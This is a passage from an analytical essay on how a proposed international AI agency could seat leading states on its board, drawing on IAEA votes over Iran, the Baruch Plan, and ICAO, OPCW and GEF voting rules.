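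The American seat probably does not explain this silence, because the United States had only one vote and the Board outvoted it nine months later over Ukraine. A simpler explanation is that most members did not want to condemn the strikes. Many were American allies, and the Board had found Iran in breach of its obligations only nine days before the United States attacked.

The United States seemed to have influence in the IAEA's plenary, where nobody has a reserved seat. In September 2025 Iran proposed a resolution there that "strongly condemned" the attacks, then put it off for a year. Its ambassador said several members had asked for the delay, according to Israel National News. Manila Bulletin's *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure* (2025) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, also blamed American pressure, citing threats and influence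 through the agency's budget. The American representative replied that the draft gave a "deeply inaccurate picture". If Iran's account is right, a large contributor does not need a reserved seat on the Board to protect itself from a vote.

One clear use of a seat is to call a special meeting of the Board. Iran wanted one after new American and Israeli strikes in early 2026, but could not call it because it was not a member. Russia requested the meeting instead, and its ambassador called this "a friendly service", according to *Russia to continue coordination with Iran, China within IAEA, if need be*, from the Russian state agency TASS. A state with neither a seat nor a member willing to make the request might not get its complaint heard at all. The meeting lasted three hours, and there is no sign that it changed anything.

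### The findings against Iran

Iran has no designated seat on the IAEA Board of Governors. The board's June 2025 finding against Iran was the first of its kind in two decades, according to *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025). The United States, Britain, France and Germany voted for it, but so did Morocco, Ecuador, Georgia and Colombia.

A seat would not have protected Iran, because a fourth vote against the finding would not have changed the result. Iran's lobbying also gained it little. Before an earlier vote in November 2024, its foreign minister telephoned his counterparts in Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan, all of which were on the Board (Iran International's *Iran threatens 'decisive' response against nuclear censure at IAEA* (2024)). None of the six voted for the June 2025 finding, but only Burkina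 Faso voted against it.

The voting threshold mattered more than any seat. All seven resolutions in the table got at least 18 votes, a majority of the whole Board, so they would have passed even if every absent or abstaining member had voted no. The OPCW's council needs the votes of two thirds of all its members to decide matters of substance. Under that rule, a resolution would have needed 24 votes on the Board, and the three 2022 resolutions against Russia would have passed, but none of those against Iran would have.

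Iran nevertheless says that the Board serves the United States. According to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, Iran's foreign minister said in June 2026 that the attacks of 2025 had begun less than 24 hours after the Board's finding, and asked whether the agency was again providing political cover for attacks. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show that the Board's members knew about the attacks beforehand or that the finding was wrong.

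The Board also had reason to act. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify what has happened to that uranium since. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) notes that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr reactor but had no access to the damaged ones. Ynet reports that the resolution of June 2026 demanded access to the damaged sites and full information about the uranium, and that only Russia, China and Niger voted against it.

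Iran's complaint is more reasonable when it concerns the bombed sites. Its ambassador said in September 2026 that safe access to them was "materially impossible" because of the American and Israeli strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The United States had bombed some of these sites and was sponsoring resolutions that blamed Iran for not opening them. The blame had some basis, since Iran could presumably have sent an account of its uranium even if nobody could enter the buildings. But the Board voted repeatedly on Iran's refusal and apparently never on the attacks. Critics of reserved seats fear this sort of uneven treatment. However, the four sponsors had only four votes, and the September 2026 resolution got 19 more from other members.

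The United States has not always got the finding it wanted from the IAEA either, despite its seat on the board. In 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that IAEA inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, cite this as evidence that the agency's staff are politically independent. The United States invaded Iraq anyway, which suggests that a powerful state may act without an agency's support if it cannot get it.

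### Exemptions and vetoes outside the Board

The NPT does far more than the Board's seat rule to keep inspectors away from the great powers' weapons. Mayhew notes that the treaty requires full safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises have accepted some inspections voluntarily, but they choose which sites to offer and can leave out their weapons work.

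All five exempt states also hold designated seats, but their exemption does not depend on those seats. Japan, Canada and Australia have held designated seats for decades and must still accept full inspections. If the United States or Russia lost its seat, it would still be exempt. Even a Board composed of their critics could not have found either state in breach of full safeguards, because neither has promised to accept them. The Board could find that Iran had broken a binding agreement, but it could only deplore Russia's actions in Ukraine.

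The Security Council veto protects states at a later stage. When the Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia and China allowed this. In September 2026 both opposed the Board's new referral, and both can veto any sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told AFP that the referral was "an exercise in futility". Iran has no designated seat, but the Russian and Chinese vetoes give it some protection.

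Chemical weapons provide similar evidence. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 for breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia supported Syria, and the Security Council did not impose stricter penalties. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's council, but Wasil notes that there was no official investigation. Any member could have requested a challenge inspection, so other governments' caution may have protected Russia more than any rule did.

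The IAEA's record therefore gives little support to the charge that its designated seats shield the states that hold them. But these votes don't show what would happen if a designated member that must accept full inspections, such as Japan, broke the rules, because no such case has come up. The record also leaves out resolutions that nobody proposed. Governments rarely propose a resolution they expect to lose, and a member that attends every meeting has many chances to dissuade them.

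An AI agency would face this test almost at once. MIRI's drafts apply the limits on training to the United States and China, so the agency could send inspectors to their laboratories from the start. If the founders instead copied the NPT and exempted countries that already have frontier models, it would hardly matter who sat on the board, since the agency could not inspect the countries most able to build superintelligence.

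### The Baruch Plan

The argument from participation can also be tested against history. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. No country could use a veto to escape punishment for a violation.

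Baruch had insisted on the last point. The American report on which he based his plan, by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, did not include it. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto and proposed a treaty that would first ban atomic bombs and require existing ones to be destroyed, leaving the system of control for later.

In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Backovsky and Bryson write that the Soviet Union vetoed the plan, but it did not use its veto until June 1948, against a Security Council resolution endorsing the commission's work. By then the talks had been failing for a long time.

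The Soviet refusal gives the argument from participation only weak support, because disputes over inspection would probably have defeated the plan even if the United States had left the veto alone. The United States did ask the Soviet Union to join an agency that could punish it by a majority vote, when most of the voters were American allies. But the Soviet Union had other strong reasons to refuse. It would have had to open its territory to foreign inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and it was building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. According to Mayhew, the commission spent six almost fruitless years arguing over how much access inspectors should have and what they could measure.

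After the Baruch Plan failed, the Soviet Union helped to found the IAEA in 1957 and accepted one vote on its Board, without a veto. The IAEA had no right to inspect Soviet bombs, so losing votes there posed little risk to the Soviet Union. The United States, Russia and China later joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it allows challenge inspections and has no permanent seats or vetoes. They probably joined because chemical weapons had become less useful to them. A government that expects superintelligence to decide which country dominates the world would see an AI agency more as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan than as it saw the IAEA.

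A reserved seat alone can't easily relieve a state's fear of inspection. Under the September draft, eight other countries could send inspectors to United States laboratories over its objections. A veto would be more reassuring, but it would also let the United States refuse every inspection. The argument from participation is therefore most convincing for a seat that carries one vote, early access to information and the right to call a meeting. These rights are useful to any government, whether or not it plans to cheat, and they don't stop the agency from inspecting anyone.

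A leading state could still leave an agency that gave it special treatment. The United States helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran but left it in 2018. Wasil concludes from this and other cases that a major power can withdraw from an agreement whenever its politics change.

### A majority against the leaders

Leading states have the opposite worry, that weaker members might outvote them and use the agency against them. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint on the IAEA's Board in 1961. Mayhew recounts that it said the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority" and wanted the seats divided equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. But the United States was the most powerful member of that majority, so the complaint is evidence that one leading state can organise weaker ones against another, not that weaker states combine against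 the leaders on their own.

Most of the recent votes fit the same pattern. Western governments put forward the resolutions against Russia, while Russia and China opposed the American-backed ones against Iran. Between 7 and 13 members abstained or did not vote each time. Many of them presumably wanted to keep good relations with both sides.

The IAEA has sometimes acted against a state that had powerful friends. In 1981 Israel lost its technical assistance from the agency after it bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq, according to Israel National News. South Africa lost its designated seat in 1977 over apartheid. Both states were much weaker than the United States or the Soviet Union, and neither penalty involved an inspection. In 2025 Iran withdrew its draft condemning the American strikes before the plenary voted on it.

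The vote of March 2026 comes closer to what leading states fear, since the United States, Russia and China all lost. But the majority included Britain, France, Canada and Australia, so it was not made up only of weak states. The resolution also did the United States almost no harm. Other countries would have much more to gain by voting together on a board that could send inspectors into American AI laboratories. They might want to see how an American company trains its models, for example, or use the threat of an inspection to bargain for access to chips.

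The nuclear record cannot show how often a hostile majority would misuse inspections, because the NPT exempts the leading states, which would be the likely targets. Weaker states would have reasons to hold back. If eight elected members of the September council inspected an American laboratory without good grounds, the United States could cut off their supply of chips, and each would be taking that risk for information it might not be able to use. China would have more use for the information and more to offer its partners, and it would need only seven of them.

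## Ways to seat leading states without a permanent hold

A treaty can give leading states a strong claim to a board seat and still let the other members remove them from it. A state is entrenched if it keeps its seat despite bad conduct or after other states have overtaken it in the technology. Existing organisations have rules against both kinds of entrenchment, but a rule that prevents one often doesn't prevent the other.

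### Seats that leading states have to win

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets safety standards for flying, has a Council of 36 states. Article 50 of its founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention (available on PacLII), requires the plenary to give "adequate representation" to three classes of state: those "of chief importance in air transport", others that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and others whose election ensures that every major region is represented. All Council seats are up for election every three years. The Convention does not define "chief importance", so the voting states decide what it means.

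In 2022 Russia lost one of these elections even though it had no opponent. FlightGlobal reports that eleven states stood for the eleven seats in the first class, and ten of them got between 147 and 152 votes. Russia got 80 and needed 86. The plenary's president called the situation "unprecedented", and the plenary moved the empty seat to the regional class.

Russia tried again in September 2025 and got 87 votes, six short of a majority, according to Reuters' *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025). Its transport ministry claimed growing support from Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, but its share of the vote was roughly 47 per cent in both 2022 and 2025. This estimate is based on the majorities required, which imply that about 170 states voted in 2022 and about 185 in 2025.

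The OPCW has a firmer test for the council seats meant for states with large chemical industries. The Chemical Weapons Convention identifies the largest industries by "internationally reported and published data", though each region may also consider other factors. One of Eastern Europe's five seats is meant for its largest producer. Russia claimed that place and held a seat until May 2024, but it has lost every election since 2023.

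| Year | Seats | Russia's votes | Winners' votes | Voters who named Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 3 | 65 | Ukraine 126, Poland 123, Lithuania 76 | 50% |
| 2024 | 2 | 56 | Czechia 128, North Macedonia 86 | 41% |
| 2025 | 3 | 51 | Slovenia 122, Slovakia 107, Ukraine 99 | about 40% |
| 2026 | 2 | 46 | Poland 117, Estonia 111 | 34% |

The 2023 and 2024 counts come from Online.UA's *Russia was not re-elected to the OPCW Executive Council* and 112.ua's *Russia has once again failed to secure a seat*. Krychkovska (2025), in *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, gives the winners' votes for 2025, and TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* gives the rest. The last column assumes that each voter had to name as many candidates as there were seats. The totals closely fit this assumption.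 In 2023, for example, the four candidates got 390 votes, exactly three for each of 130 voters. A majority of 130 is 66, the number of votes Russia needed.

Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, blamed "an unfair voting formula" that forced Russia's supporters to also vote for its rivals, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*. His complaint has some merit for 2023. The 65 voters who did not name Russia must each have named Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania, so each of these countries had 65 votes before Russia's supporters added any. If those supporters had been free to name Russia alone, all four would have tied. By 2026 the formula no longer mattered, because Poland and Estonia would have had 91 votes each without any from Russia's supporters.

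Russia also argued that it had the strongest claim under the Convention's test. One of its officials said it had almost 37 per cent of the Eastern European facilities open to OPCW inspection, according to TASS's *Russia's absence from OPCW Executive Council weakens Convention*. Another complained that outsiders were choosing Eastern Europe's representatives (TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections*). Each region does designate its own members, but the plenary elects them, and the Convention reserves places for big producers only "as a rule". Eastern Europe was not united behind Russia either. In May 2023, 18 members of the regional group asked for the secret ballot in which Russia lost a vice-chair's post at a review conference, according to FDD's *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024).

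An AI agency could create a class of states "of chief importance" in AI and leave a seat empty if a candidate failed to win a majority. This would make seats less entrenched, since a state that turned away inspectors would soon need the other members' votes to stay on the board. But it would remove few states. In ICAO's 2022 election, ten of the eleven candidates in the first class won easily, and Russia lost only after invading Ukraine. Members might also vote against a state for reasons unrelated to AI, or overlook its misconduct because they needed its trade.

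Elections can also entrench a group of allies. Tarabrin complained in 2026 that countries with the same military commitments would hold more than a third of the OPCW council's seats. If he counted correctly, they could block any substantive decision by themselves, because any 14 of the 41 members can do so.

Christoph's plan comes closest to this rule, because its plenary elects the whole board, including the leading AI nations. But those nations could also have many of the votes in the plenary, whereas ICAO's members have one each. The Chicago Convention also bars anyone with a financial interest in an international airline from representing a state on ICAO's Council, while Christoph would give company leaders seats.

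### What Russia did after losing

The main objection to making leading states stand for election is that a major state might stop cooperating after a defeat. Russia has not left either organisation. When it lost its ICAO seat in 2022, its aviation regulator called the result "political and temporary" and said it would keep working with ICAO. In 2025 Russia was still submitting papers to ICAO, asking for relief from sanctions on aircraft parts and overflights, according to Reuters' *Russia asks UN aviation agency ICAO to ease sanctions over safety concerns* (2025).

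Russia was also involved in a case before ICAO's Council about Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Australia and the Netherlands brought the case in March 2022, before Russia lost its seat. Russia withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024, saying that it did not recognise ICAO's jurisdiction, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025). This was some twenty months after it lost the election, but Russia did not link the two. When the Council ruled against it in 2025, Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice under the Chicago Convention, the American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports. An AI treaty could offer a similar appeal, giving a state that lost its seat and then a case an alternative to leaving.

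Tarabrin told TASS in February 2024 that Russia would attend as an observer and join informal consultations at the OPCW. He later said Russia had no plans to withdraw, because its industry exports chemicals that the Convention covers (TASS's *No plans to withdraw from OPCW despite deepening internal challenges*). Russia withholds the part of its dues that pays for the team investigating who has used chemical weapons. But it announced in December 2023 that it would "continue" to do so, which means the practice began before the defeat (Sputnik's *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team*, 2023). Tarabrin has also warned that further limits on Russia's rights would mean "the end of the organization in its current form", according to TASS.

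These are mostly statements to the press, and they do not show whether inspectors in Russia still get the access they had before. Remaining a member is also a low standard of cooperation. Even so, Russia has behaved better than we would expect if the objection were right.

Earlier, the prospect of an election may have made Russia less difficult in council meetings, though it apparently did not make Russia keep to the treaty. FDD, which wants Russia suspended from the OPCW, thinks Russia obstructed the council less in 2022 and 2023, possibly to protect its seat. An official told FDD that Russia had offered to support Romania as the council's chair in exchange for keeping its seat, and that the other members had refused. Still, Russia and its partners blocked the final document of the 2023 review conference, and Russian forces reportedly used banned riot-control agents in Ukraine the same year.

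A leading AI state could probably leave an AI agency more easily than Russia could. Russia needs other countries' airspace and customers for its chemicals. The United States already has most of the world's AI chips, and the agency would mainly ask it to accept limits.

But a state can stop cooperating without having lost an election for a seat. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. Nobody linked the missing payments to an election. An agency that guaranteed a leading state a seat could still lose that state's funding.

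### A second majority

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects mostly in poorer countries, began in the early 1990s with the World Bank's voting system, which bases each member's votes on its share of the capital. Developing countries objected, and the fund adopted new rules in 1994, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–19 December 2025* (2025). A proposal put to a formal vote now needs a double majority: 60 per cent of the participating countries, and countries that together have given 60 per cent of the money.

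Suppose the fund had 180 participants, 30 of them donors and 150 recipients that had given nothing. A proposal would need the support of 108 countries.

| Voting yes | Countries | Share of the money | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 150 recipients | 150 (83%) | 0% | Fails |
| All 30 donors | 30 (17%) | 100% | Fails |
| 20 large donors and 80 recipients | 100 (56%) | 70% | Fails |
| The same 20 donors and 90 recipients | 110 (61%) | 70% | Passes |

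Neither side can spend the money without the other's agreement. The fund's Council has 32 members: 14 from developed countries, 16 from developing countries and two from former communist economies. Each member represents one country or a group of countries. According to the GEF, the Council decides by consensus in practice, so there is little evidence of how the double majority would work in a bitter dispute.

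The rule works partly because no donor has given anywhere near 40 per cent of the money, so none can block a decision alone. Computing power is far more concentrated. If an AI agency with 190 members required the support of 60 per cent of the states and 60 per cent of the computing power, the United States, with 72 per cent of the computing power, would need the votes of 113 other states to have a laboratory in Brazil inspected. That would protect Brazil better than votes by computing power alone. But if all 189 other members voted to inspect an American laboratory, they would lose because they would have only 28 per cent of the computing power.

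Reversing the default would not solve this. If inspections went ahead unless a double majority stopped them, the United States could no longer block inspections of its own laboratories by itself, but the other members could never stop an inspection it supported, such as one in Brazil.

A double majority therefore limits what a leading state can impose on others, but it doesn't make the leader itself any easier to inspect. It also makes decisions harder, because a proposal can fail on either count, and this suits a state that likes the existing rules. The GEF's version also partly entrenches early donors. It counts all the money a country has ever given, so a large early donor keeps much of its weight after it stops paying.

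Of the AI blueprints, only MacAskill's plan has a clear double majority, and its draft treaty omits the second count.

### No vote in one's own case

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter provides that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" in the Security Council. It applies to decisions about settling disputes peacefully under Chapter VI, but not to sanctions or force under Chapter VII.

Some members followed the rule in the early years. In 1947 Britain did not vote when the Council recommended that it and Albania take their dispute over the Corfu Channel, where mines had damaged two British warships, to the International Court of Justice. In 1960 Argentina, an elected member, did not vote on its own complaint that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from its territory. But in 1951 Britain, France, the United States and two other members voted on Egypt's restrictions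 on ships bound for Israel through the Suez Canal, although Egypt argued that all five were parties to the dispute and should abstain.

Clear cases of a member accepting the duty to abstain are very hard to find after 1960. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Panama objected to Britain voting. Britain answered that its draft resolution came under Chapter VII, and voted for it. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine, and Norway argued that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained.

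Article 27(3) is weak because the Security Council's own members decide whether there is a dispute, who is a party to it and which chapter applies. Article 53 of the Chicago Convention is simpler. It bars members of ICAO's Council from voting on any dispute to which they are a party, even in serious cases. A state whose interests are especially affected may take part in the discussion even if it has no seat.

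In 2015 Russia vetoed a Security Council draft resolution to set up a tribunal for the downing of Flight MH17. The duty to abstain did not apply because the draft was under Chapter VII. Ten years later, ICAO's Council found Australia and the Netherlands' claims over the same disaster "well founded in fact and in law", according to ICAO. Russia could not have voted on those claims even if it had kept its seat.

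An AI treaty would need to define in advance which states count as a party, because laboratories often involve several countries. For example, if the agency wants to inspect a data centre in Malaysia that a Chinese company uses, both Malaysia and China have a stake in the result. The treaty could bar the state where the site is located and the home states of the companies that own and use it from voting on the inspection, and let the director-general apply this definition without a board vote. No blueprint contains such a rule for inspections.

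Barring a state from voting in its own case removes only one advantage of a seat. The state could still vote on its allies' cases, on the limits for training runs and on who becomes director-general, and it could trade votes with a friendly government that expected to be accused next. The chief objection to the rule is that a rival could make a flimsy accusation to take away the state's votes, which would be tempting if the state held 72 out of 100. The rule would be safer if it covered only votes on the inspection in question.

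### Caps and lists that update themselves

A cap on each member's weighted votes could fix the double majority if the treaty set it below the share needed to block a decision. Suppose the agency capped each member at 30 per cent and divided the excess among the others in proportion to their computing power. The United States would fall from 72 per cent to 30, China would rise from 10 to 25, and all other countries together would rise from 18 to 45. China and the other countries would then have 70 per cent, enough to approve an inspection of an American laboratory if 60 per cent of the states also agreed. The United States and the other countries would have 75 per cent, enough to approve an inspection of a Chinese laboratory on the same condition. The United States and China could still protect each other, because together they would have 55 per cent, leaving the others with 45, short of the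 60 needed.

Intelsat's cap of 40 per cent still let one member block votes that needed two thirds, and so would the cap in Christoph's plan. A cap of 30 per cent would take away so much of the United States' voting power that it might refuse to join. A cap also doesn't adjust to a change in standing, since a member whose share of the world's computing power fell from 72 per cent to 31 would still have 30 per cent of the votes.

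Regular recalculation deals with such changes if the new figures take effect automatically. The International Monetary Fund reviews its members' quotas, which largely determine their votes, at least every five years, using a published formula as a guide. But any change needs 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 per cent, enough to block it. The review that ended in 2023 raised every quota by half, which left members' shares unchanged. In the Council of the European Union, by contrast, most decisions need 55 per cent of the member states with 65 per cent of the population, and officials routinely update the population figures every year.

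The Chemical Weapons Convention's reference to published data falls between these two. Any government can look up the size of a chemical industry, but the Convention sets no formula and no date for a new ranking. A majority of the OPCW's council may ask the plenary to review how the council's seats are divided between regions. Asian states were seeking more seats in November 2026, according to TASS's *Russia calls on OPCW member states to support its candidacy*.

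An AI agency's treaty could set a formula and have the staff use it to publish a new list of the five leading states every two years, with no vote to confirm it. The IAEA failed to agree on weights for its criteria, so the founders might do better with one crude measure, such as computing power counted by inspectors. None of the blueprints does this. Guerreschi's early plan comes closest, since it would reduce the influence of GDP to zero by a set date.

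A new list would probably not remove the United States or China for many years, because their lead is so large. It would mostly move countries such as Britain, France and the United Arab Emirates on and off the board. A strict formula would also protect a member that behaved badly. If Russia's account of its chemical industry is right, an automatic rule would have kept it on the OPCW's council throughout the war in Ukraine.

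The agency could avoid this by using the formula only to decide who may stand. If the eight states with the most computing power could compete for five seats, a country that fell behind would lose its place on the ballot, and one that obstructed inspectors could be voted out. With more candidates than seats, the plenary could reject a leading state and still fill every seat, whereas ICAO's plenary had to leave one empty in 2022. The United States could still lose the election, and the agency would then have to enforce its limits in a country that has most of the world's AI chips but no vote on the board.
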